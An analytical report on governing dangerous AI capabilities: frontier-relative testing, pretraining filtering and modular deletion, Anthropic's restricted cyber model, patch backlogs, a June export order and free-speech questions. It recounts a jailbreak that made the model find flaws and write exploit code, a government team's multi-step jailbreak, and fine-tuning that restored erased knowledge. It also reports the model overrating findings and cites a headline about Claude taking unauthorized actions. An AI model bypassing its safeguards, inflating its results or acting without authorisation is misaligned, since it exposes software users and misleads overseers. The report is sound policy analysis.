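The November 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI bases its requirements on how an open-weight model compares with the best closed models. Tse and colleagues ask for the most scrutiny when the open-weight model surpasses them, with intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model level with the closed frontier needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance. For one well below it, a simplified evaluation and industry self-regulation are enough.

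This saves effort because most open models are far below the frontier. But the frontier moves, and a dangerous ability remains just as dangerous after a hosted model surpasses it. GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity by September 2026. If closed models go far beyond Astra, an open-weight model of Astra's ability could count as "well below" the frontier and receive only a light check. Closed releases, as well as open ones, would then loosen the standard for later open-weight models.

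The framework guards against this with fixed limits, sorting models into three zones by the risk that remains. A developer may publish a model in the green zone, where even versions stripped of their safeguards pose an acceptable risk. It should restrict or stage the release of a model in the yellow zone, and suspend the release of one in the red zone, which is for models that cross a stated danger line. These limits may not be enough, because a light evaluation may not reveal that a model belongs in the red zone. A developer would therefore need to test for the most dangerous abilities first, and use the model's distance from the frontier only to decide how much else to test.

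### Safeguards that survive retraining

Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if progress continued, and that developers would then need new methods to keep publishing safely. Worst-case fine-tuning measures the risk but does not reduce it. A developer whose model fails the test can keep the weights private or try to produce a version that lacks the dangerous ability and cannot easily be trained to gain it. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it withstands attempts to retrain the model.

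The simplest approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training text. OpenAI tried this to a limited extent with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous material and roughly halving the amount it used from several biology collections. The halving made little visible difference. OpenAI compared versions of gpt-oss and its closed model o4-mini that did not refuse requests, and o4-mini did no better in biology, although it had similar general ability and had trained without that reduction.

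Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch. On a test of harmful knowledge, the models lost 33% of their accuracy advantage over random guessing, but they kept their useful abilities. If guessing scores 25%, for example, a model that had scored 55% would drop to about 45%.

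In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowledge filtered out of a model's training data stays out. They removed material related to biological threats from the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter models, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after training, had withstood. The filtering did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities.

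But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. This is a serious limit for a model like gpt-oss, because much of its improvement in biology came from using a browser. Filtering protects best when the information is hard to find and the model would otherwise supply it from memory.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with the filtered material and another without it, but training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both models from one training run. The work was a collaboration between the research company AE Studio and Anthropic.

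The method adds small groups of extra weights, called modules, to the model, one for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text updates the virology module more often than the general weights, so the knowledge collects mainly in that module, which the developer can later delete. In principle, a company could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model on its own servers to approved laboratories.

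The team tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. By switching modules on and off, the team got this one model to perform about as well as five models trained separately on filtered data. With a module deleted, it resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models did. The same kind of fine-tuning restored nearly all the knowledge that a rival method had tried to erase after training, which suggests that the method had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

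Filtering depends on dangerous text being labeled correctly, and labels are often missing. When the researchers removed half of the labels, the modular method isolated the sensitive knowledge better than filtering did, because unlabeled dangerous text could still train the relevant module. With filtering, that text stayed in the general model's training data.

The results improved with size, up to 5 billion parameters, in that larger models lost more of a deleted subject relative to a model of the same size that had kept it. But in absolute terms, they still had more knowledge of the deleted subject than smaller models did. A capability threshold concerns absolute ability, so a very large model might remain above it after losing the module.

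Muse Spark Open is more than 160 times the size of the largest model in these experiments. Roland and colleagues also have not yet worked out how to turn a modular model into an assistant that follows instructions. They measured how well their models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out dangerous tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in its products, though in its July statement it called such research promising for open weights.

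In a November 2026 review, Tse and colleagues rank filtering training data among the most durable defences, but note that researchers still do not know which training text produces which ability. They are less optimistic about safeguards added to a finished model. Researchers have used as few as ten training examples to break leading methods for erasing a model's knowledge, and developers' tests can overstate how durable a safeguard is. Schemes that would let a model run only with an authorised decryption key remain unproven at frontier scale.

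Cybersecurity may be the hardest area to protect by removing dangerous capabilities from a model. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is specialised, so a developer can remove it and leave most of the model intact. The gpt-oss tests suggest that hacking depends heavily on general skills such as using tools, planning and persisting with a long task. Removing those skills would make the model safer, but also too limited for most programmers to want to use.

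## Claude Mythos Preview: a hosted model limited to selected defenders

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company had not built the model as a hacking tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity to its general ability to understand and change complex software, so removing the hacking skill would probably have ruined that general ability. Anthropic instead restricted who could use the model. It kept the model on servers and let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. This head start is called a defender-first window.

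### What Anthropic found in testing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on February 24, after a 24-hour safety review that the company had never before required for internal use. They found that the model could independently find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and build working attacks on them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these abilities were the main reason for withholding it.

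Mythos Preview also did better than older models on security tests. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from descriptions of them. Mythos Preview reproduced 83% with one attempt at each, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best. Another test used crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. However, that test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly every success used the same two bugs. When the testers removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still beat the older models.

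Outside testers gave Claude Mythos Preview a simulated corporate network that an expert would need more than ten hours to break into, and it became the first model to complete the attack. The network had outdated software, reused passwords and nobody defending it. The model failed to complete a simulation of industrial control equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox (a sealed-off computer for running untrusted programs). These results support the claim that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, which is narrower than Anthropic's own claim. The evidence about operating systems and browsers came from Anthropic, which could not publish most of the details while the flaws remained unpatched.

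Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The company reviewed four risks under that policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and the automation of AI research. Ordinary hacking was not among them, and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk remained low.

### Who was admitted, and on what terms

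The programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven partners besides Anthropic. They were the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip and device designers Nvidia, Broadcom and Apple; the networking and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. It priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

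Anthropic monitored this use but did not block any of it, because it had vetted the partners. Classifiers sorted suspicious exchanges into three groups. "Prohibited use" covered tasks with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm. "High risk dual use" included building exploits, which defenders sometimes need to do. "Dual use" included looking for flaws, which is most of a defender's work. Anthropic said that in a general release it would block the first group and much of the second. During the restricted period, protection against misuse depended on choosing honest partners and noticing unusual activity by them or by anyone who had broken into their systems.

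Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, announced the project's expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Every new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

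Choosing partners by the reach of their software makes sense, because one repair to a widely used product protects everyone who installs it. But a small hospital running old programs benefits only if its suppliers fix them and it then applies the updates. Anthropic selected the partners itself, and its first choices favoured companies that already had large security teams. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sold access to the model through their own cloud services. The June expansion partly answers the complaint about coverage, but about 200 organisations had access, and Anthropic conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

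### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a new version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

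Mozilla's figure is the most useful of these because it is a count of repairs. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone confirms it, reports it, writes a patch and gets users to install it. Anthropic publishes counts for most of these steps for the open-source projects it scans itself. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, and Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November figures.

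| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November column includes work by all Claude models, not just Mythos Preview. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The true backlog is smaller, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers make quietly, and because many reports were recent and maintainers usually get 90 days before the finder publishes the details. Even so, Claude was finding flaws far faster than people could repair them.

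The delay begins before maintainers receive a report. Six outside security firms check the candidate bugs, and by November they had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had reviewed. Only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had been through this check. The other 3,225 went directly to maintainers, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and may include false alarms. Anthropic also did not yet have the capacity to report some of the confirmed bugs.

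This affects small projects most. Many rely on volunteers, who were already receiving many worthless AI-written bug reports, and in May several asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Glasswing's partners could assign paid staff to the problem, but most of the 680 projects took part only by receiving reports. Anthropic has formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort through them. By November maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, or 71%, which suggests that most were at least reading them.

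Money and ownership of the code may have mattered as much as the model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product for businesses, customers used the weaker, publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as the open-source programme had recorded by November. The comparison is rough because the customers' vulnerabilities may have been less serious, but Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to businesses fixing their own code.

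A patch protects only the users who install it. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show how many users have installed the fixes, and nobody has published a figure for that. Other public data can't fill the gap. Epoch AI, a research group, examined a jump in severe vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed in July 2026. It concluded that easier discovery almost certainly caused some of the rise, but allowed for other causes. The increase in disclosures is little help in estimating how many computers remain exposed.

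### What outsiders could check

In April, outsiders had very little information. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, searched the public records soon after the launch and found 40 flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers, but only one record explicitly mentioned Glasswing.

Anthropic answered that publishing details early would help attackers. In May it began a public ledger that lists a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint computed from the text. When Anthropic later publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether the company has altered the text since posting it. But a hash can't show that a flaw is real, and the date beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash appeared.

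Nearly five months into the programme, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity reviewed the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He found that Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard but listed only 202 in the ledger, and that it had withdrawn or marked as duplicates more entries than it had marked as fixed. He put the fixed share of all findings at 0.8%, which is harsher than necessary because most of those findings were candidates that nobody had yet checked. The mismatch between the dashboard and the ledger is a fairer complaint because both figures were Anthropic's.

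Garrity also disputed the severity ratings. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's May report shows a similar gap, with reviewers agreeing about the severity of 62% of the 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Claude therefore seems to exaggerate how serious its findings are. It is less clear whether it also invents flaws. The security firms confirmed more than 90% as real, but their count includes bugs that others had already reported and some that maintainers don't intend to fix. The developer Daniel Stenberg had a worse experience with curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of five findings from Mythos, one was a genuine vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false. Five findings from one project are too few to overturn the firms'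 figure.

Garrity found 18 cases in which somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. He presents this as a drawback of slow reporting. It also suggests that other people, who could include attackers, were finding some of the same flaws without access to Mythos Preview.

### One model, two products

Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On May 22 it wrote that no company had such safeguards yet, and on June 2 it said again that they still had to be developed. On June 9 it declared them ready and put a version on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly. The restricted period had lasted nine weeks, so the first 90-day disclosure periods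 for flaws reported since the April launch had not yet run out.

In June, Anthropic sold a single model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, was for the Glasswing partners. Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers flagged requests, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It admitted that the classifiers also caught harmless requests, which it accepted in order to release sooner. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model, including legitimate ones from researchers.

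The classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tests, although nobody tried to trick it in those tests. A separate public bounty for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, produced none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic does not expect to stop every such method. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch users before they do much harm. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, noted that no independent evaluations of Mythos 5, the restricted version, were available at launch.

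Fable and Mythos share the same weights. They differ in their classifiers and list of approved accounts, both of which stay on the provider's side. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone who downloaded them could have had something close to Mythos.

Three days after the launch, a US government order interrupted access to both products. The arrangement survived, and by November it had become more like a licensing system, in which Anthropic restricts permission to use dangerous abilities, whichever model has them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, security teams and life scientists can apply through two verification programmes. Security teams can also apply to use some of the company's ordinary models with fewer cyber restrictions. One of these, the widely sold Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test with its safeguards off, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1,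 which was reserved for vetted users.

### OpenAI's "Critical" models on general release

Crossing a threshold does not dictate how a company releases a model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, but made it easier to get than Mythos Preview. Paying subscribers and developers could use Astra within days of its debut in September, although OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small approved group. OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating, and the public can use that model too.

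Anthropic withheld a model that none of its thresholds required it to withhold, while OpenAI offered the public a model that had crossed OpenAI's highest threshold. The two companies' scales don't match, but differences in wording can't explain the contrast, because Astra was probably better at hacking. Mythos Preview performed best on ExploitBench in May, but Astra later got a perfect score on the same test, though that score may be inflated.

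The Critical rating led to stricter security rules for work with the model inside OpenAI. But OpenAI's framework lets the company decide which safeguards reduce the risk enough for release, and it judged that its refusals, monitoring and account limits did.

Timing may explain much of the difference. When Anthropic made its decision in April, it did not trust any existing safeguards with a model like Mythos Preview, and it expected rivals to need six to twelve months to catch up. By September, Fable had been on the market for most of the summer, so OpenAI had a working example of a strong hacking model behind classifiers. Releasing Astra publicly also added less to what people could already buy than releasing Mythos Preview would have in April. The influence of competition is harder to judge, since neither company would be likely to list it as a reason.

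By autumn Anthropic and OpenAI had much the same design, in which the public product blocks dangerous requests and a vetted group faces fewer restrictions. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 compares it with "GPT-6 Cyber", which suggests that OpenAI also has a specialist version. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that both companies were releasing models first to select partners and slowing some releases. A threshold gave each company a reason to add protection, but whether to restrict access for nine weeks or a few days was a judgement about safeguards and rivals.

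### The November pause

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models and a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause as a way to let safety and security keep up with development. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he is ready to extend the training delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

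Anthropic has set no end date for the release pause, which will last until its filters against misuse improve. Fable 5.2, which had come out earlier that month, stayed available. The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic could still offer a new model to vetted users, as it did in April. In June, Anthropic had considered its safeguards good enough for Fable 5, but less than six months later it was unwilling to rely on them for future models. A safeguard that suits one model may have to be rebuilt for the next, and a company can do that only if it still controls access.

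Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. The training delay would also slow progress less than it sounded, because smaller-scale research would continue and make up part of the lost time, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

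Others may suspect that restraint was good for business. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is, and Glasswing introduced it to some of the world's largest companies. The Next Web noted that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1 and released Fable on June 9. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's newly listed shares rose about 7% after the November announcement. This doesn't show that the company acted for the money. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. Keeping its best model from most customers for nine weeks must have cost it sales, though it didn't believe anyone else had a comparable model to sell them.

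Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, defends the April decision on its merits. He writes that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of general caution about what it might do, whereas releasing Mythos Preview publicly would have given attackers ready-made exploits for almost all the world's important software. Anthropic's evidence was indeed much more specific than OpenAI's in 2019, and any commercial benefit to Anthropic from restricting the model doesn't make that evidence false.

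The November pause tests Anthropic's motives more than the April decision did, because customers can now switch to competitors' models. In Anthropic's own comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, and GPT-6 Astra was only a few points behind on one of the programming tests.

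## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's hosted models

In the cases so far, developers chose who could use their models, but in June 2026 the US government overrode one of those choices. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general sale on June 9 and given some of its Glasswing partners access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreigners access to either model without a licence. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that night and restored public access to Fable on July 1.

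### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

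Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. He told the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" anywhere in the world access to Fable or Mythos, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026).

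| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Some Glasswing partners |
| June 12, late evening | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved US companies and agencies |
| July 1 | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks about other partners |

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick authorised more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Their foreign employees could use it too. In his second letter, Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable in place and reserved the right to change the approved list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

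Lutnick withdrew all the June 12 controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. A publisher of open weights could hardly make that last promise. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

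Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier flags harmless programming requests more often than before. The company promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power to help with testing.

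### Two accounts of the danger

The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, reports that Lutnick named this risk in his letter. He did not include the technical evidence behind it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had described a possible jailbreak only orally.

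Anthropic thought the finding was too minor to justify a recall. The vulnerabilities it saw in a demonstration of the technique were simple and already known. It later tested eight other models on the one exploit that Fable had written for the Amazon researchers, and all eight could produce it. They included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, and Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the marginal risk of what the researchers had shown was close to zero, because anyone could get the same help from a model run on their own hardware.

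But the test covered only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. A government might reasonably worry about what else a bypass could unlock, since Fable and Mythos shared an underlying model and differed in their safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, whose team had also tested Fable. Within a few hours, the team had a jailbreak that produced malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task. Nobody has shown that this work influenced the order, but it is better evidence of weak safeguards than a few minor bugs.

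Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Neither the department nor Anthropic has published enough for an outsider to judge what the Amazon technique could have achieved.

Part of the problem was that the industry had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score each jailbreak by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must add, and how easily others could find the technique. The first criterion measures a jailbreak's marginal risk, and the Amazon finding would score low on it if Anthropic's tests are sound.

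The two sides also disagree about how much warning the company had. The source who spoke to Fortune said that nobody had told Anthropic of a national security threat before the order. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release. According to Axios, the administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to the jailbreaking concerns. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Both versions could be true if those requests came only hours before the letter. In a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick when his department had first raised the matter and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix it.

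Some observers suspected a political motive behind the order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Reuters described the label as retaliation. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) presents the June order as part of an attack on the company.

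The quarrel makes that suspicion reasonable, but other facts count against it. The complaint came from Amazon, which earned money by selling access to Anthropic's models. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. But that was a request made before launch, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties after its launch. The House members asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. Without an answer, nobody can confirm or rule out that motive.

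### How export law reached a server

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this mostly through a public list. Exporters can check the list to see whether a product needs a licence. For products not on the list, the bureau also has catch-all rules, which depend on who will receive the product and what they will do with it.

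An "is-informed" letter lets the bureau apply a catch-all rule quickly. The bureau tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, and the duty begins when the company gets the letter. The bureau doesn't have to write an industry-wide rule first, and a rival can keep selling a similar product.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second allows the bureau to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries.

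Both grounds apply only if the company is exporting something. Exporting includes shipping a product out of the country and sending software files abroad. A re-export takes the product from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer gives it to a new user in the same foreign country. A deemed export occurs when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this as an export because the person could take the knowledge home. Lutnick's letter covered all these cases, so it applied to foreign engineers at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco.

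It is much less clear that using a hosted model is an export. When a customer in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model can run on a server in the United States, which sends back only the answer and never the weights. The bureau had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) gives the condition that the foreign user must not be able to download the software or receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

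Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power. The firm also questions whether a model counts as "technology" under the existing act. The term covers information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

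The government had a good reason to want control over access to Mythos, because a foreign intelligence service that wants a working exploit doesn't need the weights if a hosted model will write it. Reddie describes officials' growing view that access to a capability can itself be a strategically significant transfer. Cremean finds that courts generally uphold agencies' export decisions, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the department a factual basis for its worry. But the firm found no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. The government's claim that Congress had already given it this control was therefore weak.

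The House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before it names an emerging technology. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick's withdrawal ended the restriction without settling the legal question. In November, the bureau regulated remote access through a public rule, which covered computing power rather than models.

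### Why published weights fall outside

Publishing weights fits the ordinary meaning of "export" much better than answering questions does. The bureau has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export. But the regulations exclude "published" software and technology, which the public can get and pass on without restrictions. Making a company apply for permission to send one foreign customer something that anyone can already get would achieve little.

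In June 2026, the government restricted a model whose provider could monitor users and cut them off, while Kimi K2.7, which could write the same exploit in Anthropic's tests, stayed available. The House members asked Lutnick, among other questions, whether open-weight models had the capability that worried him.

The government had earlier tried to control weights directly through the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. The bureau would normally refuse a licence to recipients headquartered outside 18 listed countries and territories, which included the United States, Japan, Taiwan and much of western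 Europe. Recipients headquartered inside the group could receive weights without individual licences if they met conditions such as storing the files securely.

The rule exempted published open weights, whatever the model could do. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. Suppose two closed models above the training threshold score 70 and 80 on some measure of power, and the best open-weight model scores 75. Only the weights of the stronger closed model would need a licence. If somebody then published the weights of a model that scores 85, neither closed model would need a licence.

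This rule made marginal risk a legal test. That makes sense if the government only wants to deny foreigners what they can't already get, since controlling the weights of a weaker model would achieve little. But the rule has a severe form of the ratchet problem, because one developer could free every weaker closed model from control by publishing a stronger one, and the rule set no fixed limit on how dangerous that published model could be.

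The controls on weights never took practical effect. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it planned to rescind the rule. The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, until the bureau formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The exclusion covers material that the public can already get, so a future administration might argue that it can send an is-informed letter while a developer's weights are still private. The Anthropic case gives little guidance on such a letter, because Anthropic was not trying to publish anything. A developer in China with no American business could also ignore the letter. The AI Diffusion Rule did try to cover some foreign weights trained on American-controlled chips, but only those of closed models.

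After a model's weights are published, any control has to apply to something other than the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

An order that stopped an American developer from publishing weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid publication in advance. But it is hard to decide whether weights, which are files of billions of numbers, count as speech.

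An earlier case over export controls on encryption software, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), offers a precedent. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because people can read source code and learn from it, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine.

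Others think language models have a stronger claim to protection than ordinary software. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that these models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny, so the government would have to show a compelling reason and limit speech no more than necessary. The essay calls this view contestable and accepts that lawmakers can still regulate AI systems.

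In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) defends AI outputs on the grounds that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. He draws the second argument from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a recent Supreme Court case. The right to receive information also bears on hosted models, because Americans lost access to Fable under an order about foreigners.

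The legal scholar Peter Salib answers that speech needs a speaker whom the Constitution protects. He argues that a chatbot's answers communicate nobody's thoughts, because it can produce opinions that neither its maker nor its user holds. He still allows weaker protection for tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a similar position but accepts that there may be some limits on how governments can regulate weights.

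Much of this argument is about outputs, so it settles less about weights than it seems to. Americans could have a right to read a chatbot's answers even if a company has no right to publish the weights that produce them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Yet it also classifies a restriction on open release, or on API access, as an administrative prior restraint.

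The reason for a restriction may also matter. Rozenshtein's comparison with machine instructions fits well if the government fears that a model will break into computer networks by itself, because the government is then trying to stop something the model does. If the fear is that the model will explain how to make a pathogen, the danger comes from what people would read, and the case for treating the order as a limit on speech is stronger.

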